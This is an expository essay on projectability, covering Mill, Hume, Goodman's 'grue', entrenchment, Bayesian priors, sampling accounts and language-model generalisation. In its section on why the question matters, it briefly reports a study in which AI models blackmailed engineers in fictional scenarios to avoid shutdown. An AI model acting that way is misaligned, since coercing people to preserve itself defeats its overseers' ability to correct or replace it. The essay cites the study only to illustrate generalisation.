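# Projectability: when one or a few examples are enough to learn about a whole kind

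## What does it mean to learn about a whole kind from one example?

Projectability is a property of some predicates. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing, such as "conducts electricity" or "is obese". It is projectable when finding it true of some things gives reason to expect it of things nobody has looked at. Most people will conclude that a new metal conducts electricity after seeing one sample do so, but they won't conclude that a whole tribe is obese after seeing twenty obese members. The philosopher Nelson Goodman named the subject in the mid-twentieth century. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on it since, because the same difficulty arises when a child hears a new word once and when a machine has to recognise a face from one photograph.

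The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described this puzzle in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, before it had its current name. When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, people who trust the chemist's accuracy accept that every other sample will behave in the same way, even if the chemist examined only one. Anyone who asks for the experiment to be repeated doubts that it was done properly, but still accepts that one proper experiment would be enough. Yet all the black crows ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey one in some unexplored region. "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", Mill asked, when in other cases myriads of agreeing instances do so little? He thought that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

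Europeans were right to be surer that human heads always grow above the shoulders than that all swans are white, but the length of the record does not explain why. They had seen only white swans for some three thousand years before they met black ones. Their evidence about heads was, if anything, slightly worse, since the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported people whose heads were not above their shoulders. Mill admitted that nobody could explain the difference without a better theory of induction than the usual one.

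A century before Mill, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* why one example is not enough. He remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet no one expects them all to taste the same. People become confident only after a long run of similar trials. Hume said he could not find, or even imagine, any reasoning that would support a conclusion from a hundred trials but not from one, if the hundred did not differ from that one in any way.

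Hume's larger worry was whether any argument from the observed to the unobserved can be justified without circular reasoning. Mill's question is narrower, and a complete answer to Hume would not settle it. Even a proof that induction is sound in general would not explain why it works for the chemist's sample but failed for the swans. The uniformity of nature doesn't explain this either. Mill believed that nature is uniform and that every induction relies on this, but he also thought nature "infinitely various". Nobody expects next year's rain to fall on the same days as this year's, for example. For Mill, what is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description".

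Hume allowed that a single careful experiment can establish a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he traced this to the principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which is supported by "millions" of past experiments. His own example of eggs is a problem for that principle, because eggs are as alike as objects get.

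We also can't tell from the form of an argument whether one example is enough. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, writes the traditional pattern as "Some As are B, therefore all As are B". The pattern fits both squirrels with bushy tails and electrons with a particular mass and charge. Physicists assign the same mass and charge to all electrons because every reliable measurement has given the same result. Sometimes one instance of the pattern is enough to establish the conclusion, and sometimes many instances give it only weak support. Goodman built an artificial predicate, "grue", to show how serious this problem is.

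Mill used "induction" to mean a step from some instances to all. Many psychologists use the word more widely. Kemp and Jern (2013), in *A taxonomy of inductive problems*, count as inductive any inference whose conclusion does not follow deductively from its premises. This wider sense usefully covers a guess about one more animal as well as a law about all of them. A category is any class into which a learner groups things, such as dogs, gold or the contents of an attic. A kind is a class whose members share many properties for a common reason, so that finding out about one tells you about others. Gold is a good candidate for a kind, unlike the contents of an attic. Mill had his own doctrine of Kinds, and philosophers still dispute what makes a class a kind.

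### Projecting a property and extending a category

"Learning a kind from one example" can refer to two different tasks. In property projection, the learner knows which class an example belongs to, sees a property in it, and infers how many other members of the class have that property. A chemist with a piece of new metal, for instance, wants to know how much of its class shares its conductivity. In category extension, the learner sees one or a few labelled examples and infers which other things the label covers. A child whose father points at a spaniel and says "this is a dog" does not know whether the word covers spaniels, all dogs, everything with four legs, or only the family pet.

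The two tasks are easy to confuse because they have the same form. Kemp and Jern picture a learner's knowledge as a table with a row for each object and a column for each feature or category. In both tasks the learner knows one entry in a column and has to guess the rest. In the feature task, a learner might be told that a blood test found an enzyme called X132 in Elmer the elephant. Most people would then think Ronald the rhino more likely to have it than Samuel the skunk. (This is a little wider than the chemist's problem, since the enzyme may spread beyond elephants.) In the category task, the learner is told that one of the objects is a "wug" and must decide which of the others are wugs too. The research literature has added to the confusion with inconsistent names. Kemp and Jern found the feature task under "stimulus generalization", "property induction" and "inductive projection", and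 the category task under "concept learning", "classification", "word extension" and several more, with some names used for different problems in different papers.

Being able to recognize members of a kind does not guarantee being able to judge which properties they share, or the reverse. A boy may sort dogs from cats without error and have no idea whether one dog's allergy to chicken is common among dogs. A biologist might be certain that all members of a species share a blood type and still be unable to pick out a second member. The Europeans who believed that all swans were white could tell which birds were swans, but they wrongly projected the color of the swans they had seen onto the whole kind.

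In practice, though, the tasks depend on each other. The chemist has to decide whether an alloy, or the same metal in molten form, counts as the same substance. Similarly, a black bird on an Australian river was a counterexample to "all swans are white" only once people had agreed to call it a swan.

### The next case, most cases, all cases

A postman bitten by a dog may conclude that the next dog he meets will bite, that most dogs bite, or that all dogs bite. Evidence that is more than enough for one of these conclusions may be far too weak for another. Some are also easier to refute than others, since a single gentle dog disproves the claim that all dogs bite but is only slight evidence against the claim that most do.

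Philosophers have disagreed about whether the general statement or the inference to a new case comes first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that someone who has seen many black ravens can predict that the next will be black without ever asserting that all ravens are. Venn thought the general statement was only a convenience in such reasoning, though so great a one that people can hardly avoid it. Mill gave particular cases a more basic role, holding that all inference runs from particulars to particulars. McRae (1974), in *Mill's System of Logic*, explains this with Mill's own example of the Duke of Wellington, who was alive at the time. The evidence that the Duke would die was that John, Thomas and other known individuals had died, and the sentence "all men are mortal" added nothing to that evidence.

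Conclusions about most cases have had less attention from logicians. Mill called them approximate generalisations and judged them less useful in science than in life. In life they are often enough. A person choosing a melon, for example, wants to know how melons of that sort usually taste. Psychologists have mainly studied conclusions about one more case or about all cases. In *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto distinguish "specific" arguments, such as the one from seals having a certain hormone to dolphins having it, from "general" arguments, whose conclusion is about all mammals. So an experiment in which people readily extend a property to one more species does not show that they believe it of the whole class.

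### Bayes' rule

Much of the later work on the subject uses one piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule, which gives the degree of belief a rational learner should have in a hypothesis after seeing some data. It has two inputs. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was before the data came in. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The learner multiplies them for each hypothesis and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The result for each hypothesis is its posterior. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

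P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the rule with someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of grey clouds | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day will be sunny | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
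| It will rain | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.72 |
| A forest is burning nearby | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

Fire explains the clouds as well as rain does, but it was very improbable before the clouds appeared. Perfors and colleagues (2011) compare belief to a fixed mass that data can only redistribute among hypotheses, so when rain gains belief, the other hypotheses together lose the same amount.

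The rule requires a prior, and the simplest choice is to treat every possibility as equally likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this in 1814 for events that recur. If something has happened *N* times out of *N*, his formula puts the probability of it happening again at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After a single case that is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. The logician William Stanley Jevons applied the formula to a traveller who sees a first shark with a pilot fish beside it, and gave odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark would have one too. Venn found this hard to take seriously. He asked what counted as the same event happening again, and whether it had to involve the same ocean, the same season, the same species of shark and a pilot fish at the same distance. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought it absurd to offer 2 to 1 on a generalisation from one instance.

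Keynes's complaint conflates conclusions of different strengths, since Laplace's 2/3 applies only to the next case. Suppose an island has a thousand crows, and every number of black ones, from none to a thousand, is equally likely beforehand. Somebody catches a crow at random and it is black. The probability that the next crow is black is now 2/3, and the probability that most of the crows are black is about 3/4. The probability that all of them are black is 2/1001, or about one in five hundred, which is the prior of 1/1001 times the likelihood of 1, divided by the overall chance of catching a black crow, 1/2.

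These figures would be the same for a thousand samples of a new metal, one of which has been found to conduct, yet the chemist is nearly certain that all of them conduct. An even spread of belief gives the same result for crows and metals, so it cannot explain Mill's contrast. The explanation must be something the learner brings to the data. Researchers call this an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs one. As Tenenbaum and colleagues note, formal work on machine learning has shown that a learner that starts with no constraints cannot generalise meaningfully.

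### How neural networks take in examples

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training feeds it examples and changes the weights slightly each time to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Between input and output, the network converts its input, such as a photograph or a word, into a list of numbers called a representation. Just as two numbers can fix a point on a map, a list of several thousand fixes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the distance between two points can still be measured. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on distributional semantics explains that models that learn from text give similar lists to words that occur in similar surroundings. The distance between two words therefore reflects how related their meanings are, so "spaniel" should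 end up near "terrier" and far from "carburettor".

Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are first trained on enormous quantities of text. After that, there are two main ways to teach a model something new. One is in-context learning, in which the user puts examples in the prompt, the text the model receives along with a request. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new examples and changes its weights, so the effect carries over to later prompts without them.

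A language model can generalise differently from the same facts depending on whether it was fine-tuned on them or reads them in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In one test, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name first and a description second. When it then got only the description, it almost never picked the right name. With the whole set of sentences in its prompt, it was almost always right. Another test used nonsense words so that earlier training could not help. The model was given one fact about a category, that it belonged to a certain larger category, and was asked what else followed. Here the prompt brought hardly any advantage over fine-tuning. This task only required deduction,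 because the training material also contained the facts about the larger category, but it shows that a model can hold a fact about a class without applying it to the members.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on formal languages, which are artificial sets of strings defined by grammar rules, and found that fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the examples.

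### Why the question matters

People face this difficulty every day. Tenenbaum and colleagues call it the practical problem of induction and consider it harder than the philosophers' version. Children learn concepts and the meanings of words from examples that seem far from adequate, and adults do something similar whenever they predict an uncertain outcome. Someone who generalises too little may eat the same kind of poisonous toadstool again after it has made them ill, while generalising too much can lead people to condemn a whole nation because one waiter was rude.

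Developers of AI models run into both errors in training. They can show a model only a limited number of situations, and users then put it into many others. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In 2026 the company wrote that it had not been clear at first which changes to training would generalise beyond the scenarios where it had caught the behaviour, and a change that worked only in those scenarios would have been a failure of projection.

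A learner can also generalise too far from an example. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that, on its present understanding, training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does the person no good. A model trained on that rule might generalise to being the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It would then have learned a different category of conduct from the one its trainers meant the examples to represent.

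## Why do observed cases support some generalisations and not others?

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men in the room are third sons. Goodman compared these cases in *The New Riddle of Induction*, the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The two inferences have the same form, since each goes from one A that is B to the conclusion that all As are B.

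Goodman did not count finding one third son as confirmation of the generalisation, even though it leaves one man fewer to ask. He imagined a single statement that 8497 is a prime number, that the other side of the moon is flat and that Elizabeth the First was crowned on a Tuesday. Checking the day of the coronation would leave less of the statement to check, but we would learn nothing about the moon. For Goodman, an instance confirms a generalisation only when it also makes the untested instances more credible. He called generalisations that can gain support in this way "lawlike" and the others "accidental". A lawlike statement can be false, as "all swans are white" was.

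Goodman was responding to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had tried in the 1940s to define confirmation by the form of sentences alone, much as logicians define valid deduction. Roughly, Hempel held that if something is true of all observed cases, that supports its being true of every case. Goodman invented "grue" to show that no small amendment to this definition would be enough, even though one seems able to deal with the third son.

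A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. (A blue emerald that nobody examines before *t* is grue all along, so no emerald has to change colour.) Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Each of them is also grue, because someone examined it before *t*. The same stones are therefore instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and none of them is an exception to either generalisation. Yet an emerald first examined after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

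The argument works with any property in place of blue. For example, we could define a predicate that is true of things examined before *t* if they are green, and of other things if they dissolve in water. The same emeralds would then support the conclusion that all other emeralds dissolve in water. Anyone can get equal support for any prediction by choosing a suitable predicate, which is why Goodman concluded that under Hempel's definition "anything confirms anything".

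Whether observed cases support a generalisation also depends on the class it covers. In a footnote, Goodman defined an "emerose" as an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later. All the emeroses examined so far are grue, which seems to imply that roses examined after *t* will be blue. His "emerubies" are emeralds examined before *t* and rubies not examined before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far is green, but we shouldn't conclude that the next ruby will be green, even though "green" is an ordinary predicate.

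### Background knowledge, generality and qualities

It's natural to reply that we know more than the evidence states. Samples of one material usually agree in conductivity, while men in an audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Goodman agreed that we rely on such knowledge but thought that it only moves the problem. Learning that all iron conducts makes us readier to generalise from one piece of zirconium, but not from one object on his desk. The reason seems to be that iron and zirconium both fall under a broader hypothesis, that every class of things of the same material is uniform in conductivity. But iron and the objects on the desk fall under a broader hypothesis too, that every class of things that are either all of one material or all on a desk is uniform in conductivity. The evidence about iron fits both of these. Anyone who relies on the hypothesis about materials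 and ignores the one about desks has already decided which of them is lawlike. (Goodman later gave such broader hypotheses a place in his own theory, with bags of marbles as his example.)

Generality, in the sense of not mentioning a particular room, desk or date, also fails to distinguish laws from accidental statements. "All grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", and any other statement can be reworded in the same way. A ban on every statement that has an equivalent mentioning a particular place would therefore exclude everything. A ban on only those statements that cannot be put in any other way would exclude nothing, because we can always coin a single word for "man in this room".

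The logician Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction. This would allow "green" but exclude "grue", whose meaning involves a time. Goodman answered with another predicate, "bleen", which is true of things examined before *t* if they are blue and of other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for them the meaning of "green" would involve a time.

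This answer is less conclusive than it looks. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued in 1968 that Goodman had dismissed the proposal too quickly. On Swinburne's test, a predicate is qualitative if someone can find out that it applies to a thing without knowing how that thing is related to a particular object, event, time or place. The test does not depend on how the predicate is defined. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we normally need to know the date to tell whether it is grue.

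Swinburne's proposal has a worse problem with non-qualitative predicates that do support induction. As Thorn and Schurz (2024) point out in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, "born in France" is not qualitative, yet a random sample is a good way to estimate how many members of a group were born there. Swinburne allowed such predicates, but gave qualitative ones priority where predictions conflict. Every conclusion about "born in France" has a grue-like rival, such as one about being born in France if sampled and in Japan if not. Both are non-qualitative, so his rule does not favour either.

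The test also passes predicates it should reject. Suppose we describe each person in a sample so exactly that nobody else fits the description, and then form the predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is left-handed". This predicate contains no dates or places and is true of everyone in the sample, but projecting it would lead us to expect that everyone else is left-handed. Such examples, which Thorn and Schurz trace to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, also cause trouble for several later theories.

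Appealing to simplicity raises the bleen problem too, because which of two predicates is simpler can depend on the language we start from. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, tries to avoid this by characterising the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with direct measurement. Any such account must include a criterion for direct measurement, because an instrument with a built-in clock could display "grue" without displaying the colour and the time separately.

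### Entrenchment

In the last chapter of the book, Goodman turned from the meanings of predicates to their history. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time somebody adopts a hypothesis containing it before every case has been examined. Projections of any other predicate that is true of exactly the same things also count, so the French "vert" is as well entrenched as "green".

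Entrenchment decides only between hypotheses that are still in the running. At a given time, a hypothesis of the form "all As are B" must meet three conditions:

- It is supported, meaning that people have found at least one A that is B.
- It is unviolated, meaning that nobody has found an A that is not B.
- It is unexhausted, meaning that some As remain to be examined.

Two such hypotheses conflict when they make incompatible predictions about some unexamined thing. One is better entrenched than the other if its class term or its property term is much better entrenched than the rival's and its other term is no less entrenched. It then overrides the rival, unless it conflicts with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. A hypothesis is projectable if it meets the three conditions and every conflicting hypothesis that meets them is overridden. If two hypotheses conflict and neither is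 overridden, neither is projectable. Goodman developed this version with Robert Schwartz and Scheffler in 1970 to replace several separate rules from 1955.

Here is how the rule applies to emeralds before *t*:

| | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Unviolated | Yes | Yes |
| Unexhausted | Yes | Yes |
| Entrenchment of the class term | That of "emerald" | That of "emerald" |
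| Entrenchment of the property term | Very high | Almost none |
| Result | Projectable, if no other rival survives | Overridden |

Entrenchment cannot protect a hypothesis from contrary evidence. If the emeralds found after *t* were blue, "all emeralds are green" would be violated and could no longer override anything.

"All emerubies are green" fails because of its class term. It conflicts with "all rubies are red", and although "green" and "red" are about equally entrenched, "ruby" has a long record and "emeruby" has none. If nobody had ever examined a ruby, "all rubies are red" would have no support and could not override its rival.

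The rule can also produce a tie between ordinary predicates. Suppose every animal examined on an island is brown and every heron examined anywhere is grey, but nobody has examined the island's herons. The two generalisations conflict over those herons, and all their terms are old, so neither is projectable. Andrzej Zabludowski attacked the theory in a series of papers from 1974 to 1982, arguing that ties are far more common than Goodman supposed. Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied at length.

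New scientific terms are harder for the theory to handle. "Radioactive" had no history of projection when physicists introduced it, and a rule that always favoured old words would have stopped them from using it. Howard Kahane published counterexamples in the 1960s, some to the whole theory and others to particular parts of it. The theory can accommodate new terms because a predicate can inherit entrenchment from a parent as well as earn its own. A parent is a more general predicate that applies to the class the new one picks out. "Chemical element", for instance, applies to the class of all samples of a newly discovered element. Chemists have often projected "chemical element", as when they concluded that each element has its own melting point, so the new element's name inherits a good deal of entrenchment. "Thing on this desk" inherits very little from "class of things on a desk", which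 nobody projects. Inherited entrenchment can settle a comparison between predicates when earned entrenchment does not.

This is a fair reply for new words that belong to an established family, but it is weaker when the family is new too. The first physicists to speak of radioactivity could also have defined a grue-like twin, true of things examined before *t* if they are radioactive and of other things if they are not. Neither word had been projected before. The theory gives a reason to prefer "radioactive" only if people have often enough projected older predicates that apply to the class of radioactive things and not to the class picked out by the twin. At some point, the explanation has to rest on which predicates people happen to have projected.

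Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, says that many philosophers dismiss the theory because a history of use seems too accidental a basis for deciding what to believe. If our ancestors had projected "grue" for centuries, would it have been right to expect blue emeralds? Dorst argues that the name "new riddle" is used for two different problems. Goodman wanted to distinguish the inductions we accept from those we reject, while most other philosophers want to know what makes the accepted ones reasonable.

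In the chapter on the riddle, Goodman maintains that we justify a deduction by its agreement with the rules of logic, and justify those rules by their agreement with the deductions we accept. We adjust the rules and inferences to each other until they fit. He thought that induction is justified in the same way, and that there is nothing further to ask. Carvalho (2018), in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de “indução válida”*, argues that justification in this sense has no connection with truth. A community's rules and inferences could agree perfectly and still lead it to predict the wrong colour for the next emerald.

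Dorst also doubts that the theory succeeds on Goodman's own terms, because facts about entrenchment may be no easier to get at than facts about which classes matter in nature. The doubt comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and asks what makes it true that this person meant addition by "plus" rather than "quus", a function that gives the same answers as addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 for all others. Similarly, people have so far used the word "green" only before *t*, for things that were also grue, so those uses alone do not settle whether people have been projecting green or grue. The theory needs some fact that makes it green, even though most readers will feel sure that it was.

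### Innate similarity

At the end of the 1960s, W. V. Quine tried to explain why people projected "green" in the first place. He proposed that projectable predicates are those true of things of a kind, and that kinds rest on similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue. People and other animals are born with a sense of which things resemble each other, which Quine called an innate spacing of qualities. Without it they could not learn from experience, because every new situation differs from earlier ones in some respect. Natural selection has favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. Scientists correct this sense where it misleads. Zoologists stopped grouping whales with fish, for example, and colour matters little in physics although it is very noticeable to us.

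According to Carvalho, Goodman saw no threat in psychological explanations like this. They would show that our first choices of predicate had psychological causes rather than arising by chance, but the definition in terms of entrenchment would still stand. Carvalho agrees that a natural ability to recognise kinds cannot fully explain entrenchment, but finds Quine optimistic about the reliability of induction in a way that Goodman is not.

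The appeal to natural selection has a gap, because all selection so far took place before *t*. Creatures that grouped things by grueness would have found the same food and avoided the same predators as creatures that grouped them by greenness, since the two groupings coincide for everything examined before *t*. Our ancestors' success therefore fits both hypotheses. Quine was content to use science to explain why induction works, and did not think philosophy could offer a firmer starting point. His account plausibly explains why nobody is tempted by "grue", but it gives someone who already is tempted no independent reason to stop.

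### Would the emerald have been green anyway?

In the 1970s several philosophers began to suspect that the problem lay in how the cases were sampled. Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that we may project a property only if the things in our sample would still have had it if they had not been sampled. The lobsters people eat in restaurants are red because somebody cooked them, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that lobsters in the sea are red. "Grue" fails in a similar way. *Counterfactuals and Grue*, a 2021 paper by Jared Warren, explains that an observed green emerald would still have been green if it had gone unobserved, but it would not have been grue.

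This condition does not seem to rule out the conclusion that all emeroses are green, because a green emerald would have been green even if no one had observed it. Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore added in 1980 that the things must also have belonged to the same class if they had gone unobserved. This blocks the conclusion, since an unobserved emerald is not an emerose. Peter Godfrey-Smith then met the added requirement by changing the definition to "an emerald or an unobserved rose", which an emerald satisfies whether or not anyone observes it.

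Godfrey-Smith's own remedy was to look for a confounding factor. The induction fails if the observed cases have the property because of some feature that the other cases do not all share. The emeroses in the sample are all green because they are emeralds, but roses are not emeralds. Warren objects that this blocks good inductions too. The crows we see are black because they are rich in melanin, but albino crows are not. The induction from black crows to all crows would then be unreasonable from the start, even though an induction can be reasonable when the generalisation it supports turns out to have exceptions.

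Examples like Scheffler's remain a problem for tests of this sort. Suppose someone examines five hundred snowflakes, each with a unique shape, and coins a word for "having one of these five hundred shapes". The snowflakes would have had those shapes even if nobody had looked, yet it would be silly to expect the next snowflake to have any of them.

Wolfgang Freitag (2016) focused on the learner's reasons for belief rather than on the emeralds. A predicate is discriminating if the learner knows that it applies to everything in the sample and to nothing outside it, as with "examined before *t*" in Goodman's story. The learner therefore cannot reasonably project it to other cases. If the evidence for another predicate depends on the evidence for a discriminating one, its projection is defeated too, which Freitag called derivative defeat. This happens with "grue", because we believe that the observed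 emeralds are grue only on the grounds that they are green and that somebody examined them before *t*. It does not happen with "green", because our belief that they are green does not depend on the date.

The rule rightly allows a predicate to be projected in some cases and not in others, depending on how the observer knows that it applies. One person sees that some emeralds are green and infers that each of them is "green or in the sample". Another person, who has not looked at their colour, infers the same thing because they are in the sample. Only the first can conclude that all emeralds are green or in the sample.

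Thorn and Schurz test Freitag's rule with the case of Tamara, who knows what "grue" means but can currently tell colours only with a sensor that detects whether a thing is grue. She does not know whether *t* has passed. The sensor shows that all the emeralds in her sample are grue. She then learns that the time is exactly *t*, so she must have examined them all before *t*, and she deduces that they are green. Surely she should now expect other emeralds to be green. But her belief that the sampled emeralds are green depends on her having examined them before *t*, while her belief that they are grue came directly from the sensor. Freitag's rule therefore forbids her to project green and lets her project grue.

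Tamara's concepts are like ours, but we can also imagine creatures for whom grue and bleen are the basic colours of experience. Under the rule, they should project grue, so the correct expectation about emeralds would depend on which colours are basic in one's experience. *Bet Accepted*, Dorst's reply to Freitag, similarly argues that Freitag's proposal begs the question, because it tacitly assumes counterfactual claims that a speaker of the grue language would dispute. This objection also bears on Jackson's account, since a grue-speaker could insist that an observed emerald would still have been grue if it had not been observed. In later joint work with Alexandra Zinke, which Zinke presents in *Induction and Independence*, Freitag attributes the difference between green and grue to a background belief that defeats the grue hypothesis, and of which only the green hypothesis is independent.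 Freitag and Zinke develop the idea using both a formal theory of belief revision and Bayesian probability.

In 2023 Warren tried to combine the lessons of all these theories into conditions for a good projection. The sample must be large, and how we collect and inspect things must not affect which things are in the class or which have the property. Our method of collecting must also be able to reach every member of the class. Someone who collects emeralds only in North America cannot conclude that all emeralds are North American. We must have no other evidence that the unsampled cases differ from the sampled ones. The premises must also not rest on another projection that fails one of these tests. This last condition is a broader version of Freitag's rule.

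According to Warren, if all these conditions hold, the induction is reliable whether or not the learner has thought about them. Someone who sincerely believes that they hold for "grue" may be reasoning sensibly from that belief, but the belief is false. This separates whether a learner is reasonable from whether the method works, two questions that earlier writers had treated as one. The requirement that we be able to reach every member of the class is severe, since nobody can collect emeralds from the distant past or the far side of the galaxy. Warren replies that conclusions about such remote cases usually rest partly on inference to the best explanation, so they are not pure induction. Thorn and Schurz object to the last condition, which they say gives the same wrong answers as Freitag's rule in the cases of Tamara and of creatures who perceive grue directly.

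### What random sampling can do

Thorn and Schurz begin with the conditions under which induction works best, and then ask which predicates it works for. The first condition is that sampling is random, so every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. The second, which they call domain stability, is that drawing one sample rather than another doesn't change what the things are like in themselves. Being green depends on what a thing's surface is like, so under domain stability a green stone is green whether or not we draw it, but whether it is grue depends on whether we draw it.

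One simulation drew random samples of 100 from a domain of 10,000 objects, with a million trials for each possible frequency of a property in the domain. For an ordinary property, the frequency in the sample differed from the frequency in the domain by less than 0.04 on average, even in the worst case, when half the objects had the property. An object has the corresponding grue-like property if it is in the sample and has the ordinary property, or is outside the sample and lacks it. If every object has the ordinary property, then everything in the sample has the grue-like property and nothing outside does. The grue-like property's frequency is therefore 1 in the sample but 0.01 in the whole domain, an error of 0.99.

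A grue-speaker might try to run the simulation the other way round, with grue held fixed and green depending on the sample. Thorn and Schurz accept that a computer can do this, given different instructions, but deny that the world can, because green is an intrinsic property and grue is not, whatever language anyone speaks. They cite common sense and physics as evidence that anyone who disagrees is mistaken about a fact. They admit that this evidence depends on induction, but they aim to explain why some inductions are better than others, not to solve Hume's problem. Goodman's critics had been looking for an asymmetry between green and grue that does not depend on language, and the difference between intrinsic and non-intrinsic properties is a good candidate.

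The account is also very permissive. The ordinary property in the simulation was just a set of objects picked at random, with nothing in common, and the samples were still a good guide to its frequency. So a property does not have to be natural to be projectable from a large sample. (Thorn and Schurz find that naturalness does help when samples are small.)

Extra rules are needed when a projection conflicts with background knowledge. Suppose every object has a unique mass and we have weighed everything in the sample. "Has one of these masses" is then an intrinsic property that all the sampled objects have and no others do, much like the five hundred snowflake shapes. Thorn and Schurz rule out projecting a predicate when our grounds for applying it to the sample depend on another predicate that we know has a different frequency outside the sample. This restriction applies only if the other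 predicate was fit for induction before sampling, so it does not stop Tamara from projecting green.

These rules lead to a surprising result in an example from Eric Johannesson, where a device outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000. If we try a thousand inputs at random, some function will fit all the results, but so will many others that differ on the untested inputs. Thorn and Schurz conclude that we cannot project any of these functions from the sample alone, even if the device has given 1 for every even number tried and 0 for every odd one. To expect the pattern to continue, we need prior reasons to think the device is likely to follow it.

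Neth's *Random Emeralds* applies random sampling directly to those prior expectations. Suppose we will observe ten emeralds in random order, and "all emeralds are grue" means that the first five will be green and the other five blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can appear in 252 orders. If colour has nothing to do with when we observe a stone, all 252 are equally likely, so the grue hypothesis cannot have a prior probability above 1/252. If only the first five are green, the limit is 1 in 15,504 with twenty emeralds and 1 in 2,118,760 with fifty. No such limit applies to "all emeralds are green", because ten green emeralds can appear in only one order of colours.

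The same argument fails when a grue-speaker makes it with the words exchanged, as Neth shows with two emeralds. If every order of grue and bleen were equally likely, "first grue, then bleen" would be exactly as probable as "first bleen, then grue". In our words, two green emeralds would be exactly as probable as two blue ones. Random sampling does not require this, since someone may draw two emeralds at random with a probability of 0.6 that both are blue and 0.4 that both are green. The grue-speaker therefore needs an extra belief about the world, that greenness is connected with the time of observation, which the choice of vocabulary does not supply. Neth leaves open what grounds our own belief that there is no such connection, and suggests that it may be a mistake to look for objective grounds.

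Together these arguments explain well why we should not expect the next emerald to be blue. They are much less help in explaining the difference between the copper and the third son. "Third son" is an old and familiar term, whether a man is a third son does not depend on whether he has been asked, and a large random sample of men would give a good estimate of how many third sons there are. The term passes the tests that "grue" fails, but finding one third son still gives no reason to think that everyone in the room is one.

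The methods that deal with grue are also weak when there is only one case. Under Thorn and Schurz's ideal conditions, the frequency of a property in a sample of one is always 0 or 1, so if half the domain has the property, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. Neth's limit makes the grue hypothesis very improbable without making the green one probable. If every number of green emeralds is equally likely beforehand, one green emerald supports "all emeralds are green" as little as one black crow supported "all the crows are black". A chemist who trusts a single sample of a new metal must have some reason to expect samples of the same metal to be alike.

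## What in the world makes one sample a good guide to the rest?

In her doctoral thesis of 1903, Marie Curie described the crystals of radium chloride as long needles that looked exactly like crystals of barium chloride. She had only a few tenths of a gram, extracted from several tons of uranium ore residue through thousands of crystallisations. Yet she was describing radium chloride in general, and ten years later the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated her description for all radium salts without qualification. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) uses this case to argue that an induction is good because of facts about its subject matter, never because of its logical form.

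Curie's inference has the form "some samples of radium chloride are B, therefore all samples are B", where B means "crystallises like barium chloride". Norton (2019) points out in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* that many other things were true of the same samples. They were in Paris, they weighed less than half a gram, and Curie herself had prepared them. Nobody would conclude that these things are true of all radium chloride. The choice of class matters just as much. The samples were also radioactive substances and substances in Curie's laboratory, but it would have been foolish to conclude that everything radioactive, or everything in the laboratory, crystallises like barium chloride.

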